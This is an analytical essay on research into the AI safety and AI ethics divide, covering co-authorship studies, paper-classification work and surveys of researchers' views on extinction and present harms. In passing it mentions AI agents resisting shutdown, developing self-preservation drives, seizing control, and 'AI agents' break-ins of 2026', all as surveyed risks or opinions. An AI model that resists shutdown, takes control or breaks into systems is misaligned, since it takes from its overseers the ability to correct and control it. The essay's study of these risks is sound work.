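According to the abstract of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, 5% of papers account for over 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results give this figure for authors, not papers. Someone who has written with both a safety researcher and an ethics researcher links the two in a chain. Roytburg and Miller found the shortest such chains between safety and ethics researchers and counted how many ran through the people with the most co-authors. They repeated the count after shuffling the safety and ethics labels, and again after randomly rewiring the network while keeping each person's number of co-authors unchanged.

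| Shortest chains that run through | Real network | Shuffled labels | Rewired network |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best-connected 1% of authors | 58.0% | 52.9% | 38.3% |
| The best-connected 5% | 88.1% | 86.4% | 77.0% |
| The best-connected 5%, after removal of 200 top authors | 50.8% | 47.5% | 18.3% |

The top 5% still carry 86.4% of the chains when the "safety" and "ethics" labels are shuffled at random, so the concentration has very little to do with the divide. In almost any field, a few people write with a great many others, and most chains run through them. Safety research also depends on such people to connect its own researchers. *What holds AI safety together*, a LessWrong post by social science PhD students, maps the people who wrote 200 safety papers. Fewer than a tenth of them had more than one affiliation, but that group made up over 60% of the quarter of authors who did most to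 connect the others.

Roytburg and Miller also removed the best-connected authors in batches, and concluded that the links between the fields are extremely fragile, because they decay far faster than in the comparison networks. Their figures don't support this. When they removed 200 people, the top group's share of chains fell by 37 points in the real network, by 39 with shuffled labels and by 59 in the rewired one. They also report that the chains through the top 1% vanish entirely after they remove 100 authors. But 1% of 4,564 is about 46 people, so this is probably because all 46 were among the 100.

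Removing the 200 authors with the most co-authors raised homophily, the share of collaborations within a field, from 83.1% to 89.7%, and removing the top 400 raised it to 90.7%. The share of collaborations between the two fields therefore fell from about 17% to 9%, which means the people with the most co-authors account for a disproportionate share of them. A calculation on past papers can't show whether others would take their place if they all retired.

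Links between papers also seem to cross fields more often than links between people. When Roytburg and Miller connected every two papers that had an author in common, 71.2% of the links stayed within one field. For safety papers the figure was 46.5%, so a link from a safety paper was more likely to lead to an ethics paper than to another safety paper. Prolific authors strongly affect these figures, since someone with 20 papers creates 190 links, but they do publish in both fields.

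The distances between authors are even harder to reconcile with two isolated communities. The next table gives the share of author pairs connected by a co-authorship chain of a given length, where two co-authors are one step apart.

| Longest chain allowed | Two safety researchers | Two ethics researchers | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three steps | 4.1% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Five steps | 23.6% | 15.0% | 16.9% |
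| Seven steps | 40.0% | 29.5% | 33.8% |

Roytburg and Miller emphasise that 16.9% is well below the 21.5% they would expect if the labels were random. But within five steps, an ethics researcher can reach a larger share of safety researchers than of ethics researchers. The divide is clearest among close colleagues, and by seven steps the difference is no longer statistically significant.

### Four ways to treat the other field

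Researchers can take another field seriously without co-writing papers with anyone in it, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked at what papers say about the other field. The October 2026 version of their study covers 3,555 papers, about half from each field. They rate each paper from 1 to 4 on engagement, which is how directly it discusses the other field's positions, and on integration, which is how far it brings both fields' concerns together. Scores of 3 or 4 count as high, and the combinations of high and low scores give four possible modes.

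| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 26 (1.5%) | 6 (0.3%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 24 (1.4%) | 48 (2.7%) |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 21 (1.2%) | 38 (2.1%) |

Across both fields, 95.4% of papers fall under disengagement. Only 163 fall into other categories: 72 under coexistence, 59 under bridging and 32 under confrontation. Nineteen papers had no full text to rate. In a confrontational ethics paper, researchers might argue that worries about loss of control assume abilities that deployed systems often lack. In a bridging paper, they might use a safety technique, such as training a model on human judgements, to examine whose moral views the model should learn.

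A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field, though mostly in passing, so disengagement doesn't mean that researchers are unaware of it. The standard for engagement is also strict. An ethics paper about alignment gets the lowest score unless it discusses safety researchers' positions or the relationship between the fields. Most papers in any science would probably fail such a test. A study of how to measure bias in hiring software, for example, has no particular reason to discuss extinction. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't report how often papers in other neighbouring fields discuss each other's work.

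### A language model as judge

GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, assigned the scores. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 of the papers, including all 172 that the model had first placed outside disengagement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was initially 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration, which is mediocre. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it and changed their own scores if they found the reasons convincing, which raised kappa to 0.68 and 0.62. They call this an independent check, but their revised scores were not independent of the model's because they had read its reasons before revising.

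The 95.4% figure would change little even if the model had misclassified many papers. The researchers checked only 100 of the papers it had placed under disengagement. If it had misplaced 2% of the rest, about 65 more papers would belong in the other three modes, and disengagement would still be above 93%. The split among the 163 papers in those three modes is less certain. With only six confrontational safety papers, two or three changed scores would alter it considerably.

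The choice of papers probably matters more than the judge. For safety, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh started with the papers from *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of mostly peer-reviewed work. *AI Safety for Everyone* concludes that safety research is much broader than existential risk. They then added papers from a list of individual researchers and 35 organisations. The list includes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but also Meta, OpenAI and Google Research, which publish a lot of ordinary machine learning research. Yann LeCun, who did not sign the 2023 statement on extinction, co-wrote one of the added "safety" papers, which is about a way of training networks without labelled data.

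The most frequently recorded risk in the safety papers was "suboptimal modeling choices", which appeared 282 times, compared with 37 for recursive self-improvement and 34 for agents that resist being shut down. An engineer who leaves AI ethics out of a paper on handling noisy data isn't dismissing the field. In the ethics papers, bias in automated decisions came up 843 times, but copyright and other intellectual property only 16 times. Artists and writers may share opponents with AI ethics researchers, but their main complaint, about copyright, is a minor subject in the research.

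Neither study includes posts from LessWrong or the Alignment Forum, a similar site for technical work, although much of the catastrophic-risk tradition developed there. Roytburg and Miller also left out company reports and papers that had not been peer reviewed. Their collection has 1,349 papers from the two ethics conferences but only 112 from the conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, so most of the safety papers come from general conferences. People who write mainly on the forums seldom publish with ethics researchers, so including them would probably make the fields look further apart. It would also show more arguments between them. Gebru, Bender and their opponents have argued mostly in open letters, interviews and posts, and peer reviewers may well remove the sharper remarks from papers.

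*What holds AI safety together* uses 200 papers picked by hand from reading lists and forums, out of concern that keywords would distort such a fragmented field. Commenters objected that 200 was far too few and that the selection was what one circle of people regards as the canon. A researcher studying the catastrophic-risk camp needs a list like that, but a wider list is better for finding out what "safety" covers in published research.

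### Problems they share

The fields have more in common than their citations suggest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that both study how to explain what a model is doing, how to stop people from misusing it, and how to learn what people value. They often ask different questions about the same thing:

- **Training data.** Ethics researchers want records of it so that companies can be held to account, including for the use of copyrighted work. Safety researchers want to know what a model has memorised and how well it copes with new material.
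- **Changing conditions.** When the people who use a system differ from those in its training data, ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair and safety researchers ask whether it still works.
- **Tests.** Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a tool meant to detect whether a model "believes" a sentence may only be detecting the word "not".

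The fields meet most directly over alignment. About a third of the confrontational papers and a quarter of the bridging papers deal with methods for learning human preferences, compared with a tenth of the disengaged papers. The bridging papers use these methods to examine whose values a model should follow, while the confrontational papers express doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. Christiano's definition of alignment left this question open. None of the 91 bridging and confrontational papers deals with making models robust against attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers do.

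The two fields have a practical reason to cooperate on such problems, because a remedy from one can cause a harm that the other tries to prevent. Filters that reduce toxic language, for example, can make a model worse at handling the speech of marginalised groups. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want researchers to study these conflicts together. Kasirzadeh has an interest in recommending this, since she already works in both fields. She co-wrote a 2021 paper on the ethical and social risks of language models and a 2024 paper on the unsolved problems of making them safe.

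### Hostility or specialisation?

Roytburg and Miller suggest that the separation stems from two disputes, one over the distraction claim and the other over engineers' complaint that ethics researchers' recommendations are too vague to build into a model. This may be true, but a co-authorship network contains no information about motives.

Researchers often keep to small circles without disliking people outside them. In *Community Structure and Patterns of Scientific Collaboration in Business and Management*, Evans, Lambiotte and Panzarasa (2010) found that British business scholars mostly wrote with people at their own institution and tended to choose people nearby when they looked elsewhere. AI ethics and AI safety have different conferences, funders and training, so their members would seldom meet even if they admired one another. Evans and colleagues also point out that co-authorship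 doesn't capture a good deal of the help researchers give each other, such as comments on a draft or advice after a talk.

Separating preference from opportunity requires comparing people with the same opportunities. Research on gender faces the same problem, because women in a mostly male field will mostly write with men whatever they prefer. *Gender-based homophily in collaborations across a heterogeneous scholarly landscape* (2019) therefore first estimates how much same-gender collaboration the make-up of each subfield would produce by itself. For AI, one could take researchers at the same university who all study how models work inside, and check whether those who have published on safety still avoid writing with those who have published on ethics. One could also run the same analysis on two neighbouring fields with no feud between them, such as machine translation and speech recognition.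 If the figure there were also around 83%, hostility would explain little of the separation between safety and ethics.

Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's framing outright, which fits the hostile tone of the replies to the 2023 letters. But only 26 of roughly 1,760 ethics papers do this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recorded 1,254 positions on particular risks and remedies in the 163 papers that engage with the other field or integrate its concerns. Fewer than 2% of those positions contested the risk or remedy in question.

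A lack of citations between the fields is harder to interpret, because people who despise a field may not cite it. It would help to know how homophily changed over time, but Roytburg and Miller report a single figure for the whole period, although their data include papers from before and after the open letters of 2023. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the wording of the two fields' papers year by year and found that it has grown more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. They warn, however, that researchers' use of AI writing tools may be making all papers sound the same.

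## What surveys of AI researchers say about extinction and present harms

Papers don't always reflect what AI researchers worry about, so several groups have asked them directly. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that only 3% of AI researchers put existential risk first among their worries. Two years earlier, AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, had reported that more than a third gave at least a 10% chance to AI causing human extinction or something as bad. Both results can be true because the surveys asked different questions.

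### "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

O'Donovan's team at University College London (UCL) collected the names of people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive since 2020, including AI specialists, scientists who apply AI in other fields, and social scientists who study it. In the summer of 2024, the team emailed 99,516 of them, picked at random. About 7,600 started the survey, 5,318 finished it, and the team analysed 4,260 responses. The published response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started. The rate was 4.3% if only the analysed responses are counted.

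The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote an answer. The researchers sorted the answers by hand into about fifty categories, placing each answer in up to three.

| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Privacy | 4.0% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
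| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Environment | 1.3% |
| Training data | 1.1% |

The 3% is about 126 people. Karanam, the team member who did most of the sorting, adds in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that a larger group worried about the control or alignment of advanced AI, though it was larger by only about 23 people. Together, the two categories make up at most 7.4% of answers. Adding three smaller categories that might belong with them ("advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment") brings the total to at most 12%.

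O'Donovan and colleagues call the 3% a corrective to AI safety's focus on speculative risks. But the table doesn't strongly support the present-harms camp either. Only 4.5% of the researchers surveyed worried most about bias, and barely 1% about where training data comes from. The most common answers were about what people do with AI, and many were vague. Karanam notes that few respondents who mentioned misuse described a particular case, so "malicious use" could mean anything from a faked video to a bioweapon.

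Other answers in the same survey show concerns that the question about "one thing" missed. Although only 1.1% named training data as their main worry, more than 65% thought companies should face some limit on the text and images they train on, either by asking creators' permission or by letting them opt out. Only a quarter would let companies use anything publicly available. When researchers picked possible harms from a list, 77% chose misinformation and 65% chose the use of personal data without consent (Tech Brew, 2025). The 3.4% therefore doesn't show that AI researchers are indifferent to extinction, just as the 1.1% doesn't show that they are indifferent to copyright.

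### How likely is extinction?

In October 2023 AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15%. The survey gave each participant one of three versions of a question about extinction, to test whether wording affected the answers. The table compares the most general version with UCL's question.

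| | UCL | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | "What probability do you put on future AI advances causing human extinction", or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power? |
| Form of answer | A few words of the person's own | A percentage |
| People who answered | 3,718 | 1,321 |
| Result | 3.4% named existential risk | The median was 5% and the mean 16.2% |

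The mean is much higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Across the three versions, 41% to 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. Nearly all respondents answered a separate question about the long-run effects of AI that outperforms people at every task, and 38% gave at least 10% to "extremely bad" outcomes such as extinction.

A researcher who thinks AI has a 10% chance of ending humanity, and is almost certain to fill the next election with fake videos, may well name the videos as her biggest worry. If both surveys describe the same population, at least a third of AI researchers give extinction or something as bad a 10% chance or more but name a different worry first (38% minus 3.4%).

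This is awkward for both camps. The catastrophic-risk camp often multiplies the chance of a disaster by its size, and by that calculation a 10% chance of extinction should take priority over almost everything else. Most researchers who give such numbers evidently don't rank their concerns that way. But the present-harms camp can't say that the people who build AI consider extinction a fantasy.

When AI Impacts asked about concern instead of probability, its results looked more like UCL's. Respondents rated eleven things that might happen in the next thirty years, and 86% thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. The figure was 73% for dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and 71% for worsening inequality.

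The AI Impacts survey also included a small test of the argument over what "safety" means. Some respondents read a definition of AI safety research whose examples included long-term existential risk but not bias, while others read the same definition with work on bias added. Both groups then said how much society should prioritise such research. Mentioning bias made no significant difference, and overall 70% wanted safety research to have a higher priority. This is some evidence against the fear that safety work loses support when it is associated with bias, at least among AI researchers. Politicians, whom Albergotti was worried about, might react differently.

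Respondents were less sure about the catastrophic-risk camp's other demands. Just over half considered alignment a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. About 35% said slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, while 38% said faster progress would. Opinion may have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. However, AI Impacts asked about the pace of AI in general, so the change may be smaller than it looks.

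AI Impacts repeated its survey in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025. So neither AI Impacts nor UCL has published answers that researchers gave after the AI agents' break-ins of 2026.

### Funders, framing and the people who didn't answer

The AI Impacts results made headlines in January 2024, and several researchers objected. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects their objections, the first being that AI Impacts has received funding from Coefficient Giving and other backers of effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that money for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. Much of the funding was spent on paying respondents $50 each, to get replies from people with no interest in the subject.

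A funder can't change how thousands of respondents answer a survey, but its interests may affect which questions they see. Researchers' own views may have the same effect. No one has complained of a link between the UCL team and effective altruism, but the team thinks the public debate exaggerates extreme risks, and it chose a question that gives those risks no special prominence.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, declined an invitation to participate after reading the questions. He objected that some of them required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. The question behind the 38% included that assumption. The three extinction questions were worded without it and produced slightly higher figures, so the assumption probably didn't inflate the results.

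Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the question about extinction didn't specify how it would happen. One of the three versions did give a cause, which was people being unable to control advanced AI. The median answer to that version was 10%, twice that of the general version. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the result suggests that many were expressing a rough level of unease rather than calculating a probability.

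Wording can change estimates far more than this. In 2023 Karger and colleagues gave college graduates examples of unlikely events, such as death by lightning, and asked them to express the risk of extinction from AI as "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way. Grace replies that only one study has found this, and that people who mean a tiny number would enter 0% or 1%, not 5%. She also points out that AI researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers. These are decent reasons to believe that respondents saw a real danger, but they don't justify treating 5% as a measurement of it.

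Grace concedes that the question combines extinction with humanity's permanent loss of power, and that some respondents wrote in disasters other than extinction. A newspaper that reports "a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity" therefore misstates what the survey asked.

Respondents also have a poor record as forecasters. In 2023 they gave AI an even chance of solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, within 27 years. AI did so in less than three. They expected AI to progress more slowly than it has, though that doesn't show they were wrong about extinction.

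The hardest objection to settle is that the people who answered may not be representative. Margaret Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face, pointed out that AI Impacts didn't recruit from FAccT or the other main ethics conference. She ignored her own invitation because she doesn't do extra work for strangers, and she suspected that junior people and those keen to be heard were more likely to reply.

AI Impacts took more care than most to avoid selection bias. Its invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal version of October 2025, that most demographic groups responded at similar rates. The best evidence against selection bias comes from respondents who said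 they had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part to raise the alarm, and their median estimate of the probability of extinction was also 5%.

Even if researchers who give extinction at least a 10% chance were twice as likely to take part as everyone else, a result of 40% among respondents would mean 25% among all those invited, which is still a large share. The UCL figure could instead be too low. If people who worry most about existential risk were only half as likely to answer, the true share would be between 6% and 7%, still a small minority.

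Grace thinks UCL's methods were worse than hers in most respects. She gives UCL's response rate as 4% and her own as 15%, but her figure counts everyone who entered any answer, while the 4% counts only the responses UCL kept. If everyone who entered any answer is counted, UCL's rate is 7.6%, about half of hers. UCL also didn't pay respondents, and O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to answer.

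### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Neither survey explains why researchers disagree. Field (2025) tried to find out in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (P(doom) is slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field asked 111 people with machine learning experience how far they agreed with nine statements and how well they knew certain concepts. About one in ten of those invited replied, and most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading conference.

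The answers fell into two clusters. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They also wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an uncontrollable agent expected advanced systems to develop a drive to preserve themselves, and thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Responses to the UCL survey were similarly divided. Among researchers who considered AGI inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment and 2% about hype. Among those who did not, the figures were 1% and 10%.

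The clusters are tendencies, and many people don't fit them. In Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least 20% must have agreed with both. That position is reasonable, since someone can think the loudest warnings are exaggerated and still want engineers to take precautions.

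Field's most striking claim, made in the abstract, is that only 21% of experts had heard of "instrumental convergence", safety researchers' name for the argument behind the paperclip example. But in the detailed results, 37% knew at least a little about the idea, including the 21% who knew it well or fairly well. The other 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. Many experts also knew little about standard ideas in their own field. For instance, 43% knew little or nothing of "empirical risk minimization", the principle of choosing the model that makes the smallest errors on its training data.

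Respondents who knew the safety concepts were slightly more worried. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The largest gap was over whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways for people to supervise systems more capable than themselves, 15% agreed that we can, compared with 41% of the rest.

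Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. The link could just as plausibly run the other way, because people who already fear AI have more reason to read about it. The sample also includes some professional safety researchers, most of them from the fellowship that paid for the study. There were apparently only seven, since every average Field prints for them is a multiple of one seventh, and none of them can have agreed about the off switch. Without them, the share of people familiar with scalable oversight who agreed would rise from 15% to about 21%. A gap would remain, but it would rest on four people out of nineteen and could easily be due to chance.

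Field tested whether reading changes minds. Participants read one of four short texts: a summary of alignment worries by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an older warning about technology in general, a dramatic account of the near future, or, for comparison, a news story that didn't mention existential risk. Their opinions barely changed, and the differences between the texts were not significant. With 87 people spread over four texts, the experiment could have detected only a large effect, and five minutes of reading is very different from years of familiarity. But the experiment doesn't show that learning the concepts makes people worried. The AI Impacts result for people who had hardly thought about the subject also suggests that a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance without having read any of the literature.

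### Disagreement among people who work on AI safety

Surveys of AI researchers do not measure the opinion of the AI safety movement. Most respondents don't work on safety, and only 10% of those in the AI Impacts survey described the effects of smarter-than-human machines as a particular interest. Many people in the wider movement, such as union organisers, illustrators and child-safety campaigners, do no AI research, so they were not surveyed.

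For the catastrophic-risk camp, McLean's interviews from March 2023 to February 2024 are more useful. All 17 interviewees took existential risk seriously to some degree, but they disagreed about what form it would take. Seven accepted some version of the scenario in which a misaligned AI seizes control, while two argued against it. Alex Turner thought language models had turned out to understand requests sensibly, and that an AI would take over only if a person told it to. Nora Belrose put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1% and the chance of disastrous, permanent inequality at about 5%. Gillian Hadfield feared that people would stop trusting banks, courts and other institutions once unreliable AI ran them.

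They also disagreed about what to do. Belrose favoured openly available models because they would spread power, while another interviewee regarded the misuse of such models as an existential threat. Six interviewees were enthusiastic about research into models' inner workings, and two opposed prioritising it. Three wanted to slow AI development in some way, but three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake, partly because a pause would leave researchers with only weak models to study.

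McLean's question about the movement's mistakes produced the longest list of answers. Nine people thought it had relied too heavily on abstract argument, and eight called it too insular. Two of the eight said that safety researchers had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics. One of them, Adam Gleave, pointed out that both fields want independent audits and more testing, and that stopping a model from saying toxic things is a good exercise in alignment. Five thought it was probably bad that people worried about safety had helped to found OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. Daniel Filan compared this to discovering that people "super concerned about climate change" had founded the three biggest oil companies. People in the movement were therefore already arguing about Anthropic almost three years before the MisAnthropic Statement.

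McLean didn't ask every interviewee every question, so these counts show only how many raised a point. Several interviewees criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, but nobody from it was available for interview.

In February 2026 the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed their invitees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, five times the figure AI researchers had given AI Impacts for the next hundred years. Even among these people, whose careers centre on this risk, estimates ranged from 5% to 95%.

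Their priorities were less predictable. When asked where the field should put more resources, 43 of the 59 chose the danger that people will use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent dictatorship. On average they wanted slightly less for work against takeover by misaligned AI, mainly because of those who expected AGI after 2032. Only 15% named technical safety research among the areas that most needed significant extra resources, well behind advocacy and policy. They could still fear misaligned AI, since someone can consider it the greatest danger and think that the next million dollars would do more good elsewhere, just as the researcher in the earlier example can fear extinction and name fake videos first.

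Critics replied that the organisers had invited people with similar views, and that widely read papers circulated before the event had urged more work on the danger of people seizing power with AI. One organiser answered that most of those papers were prominent because attendees had voted for them, and that many people had formed their opinions beforehand. The critics also thought that allies of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and campaigners for a pause were underrepresented. If so, the survey and McLean's interviews both miss much of the camp's most pessimistic wing, and the camp is more divided than either suggests.
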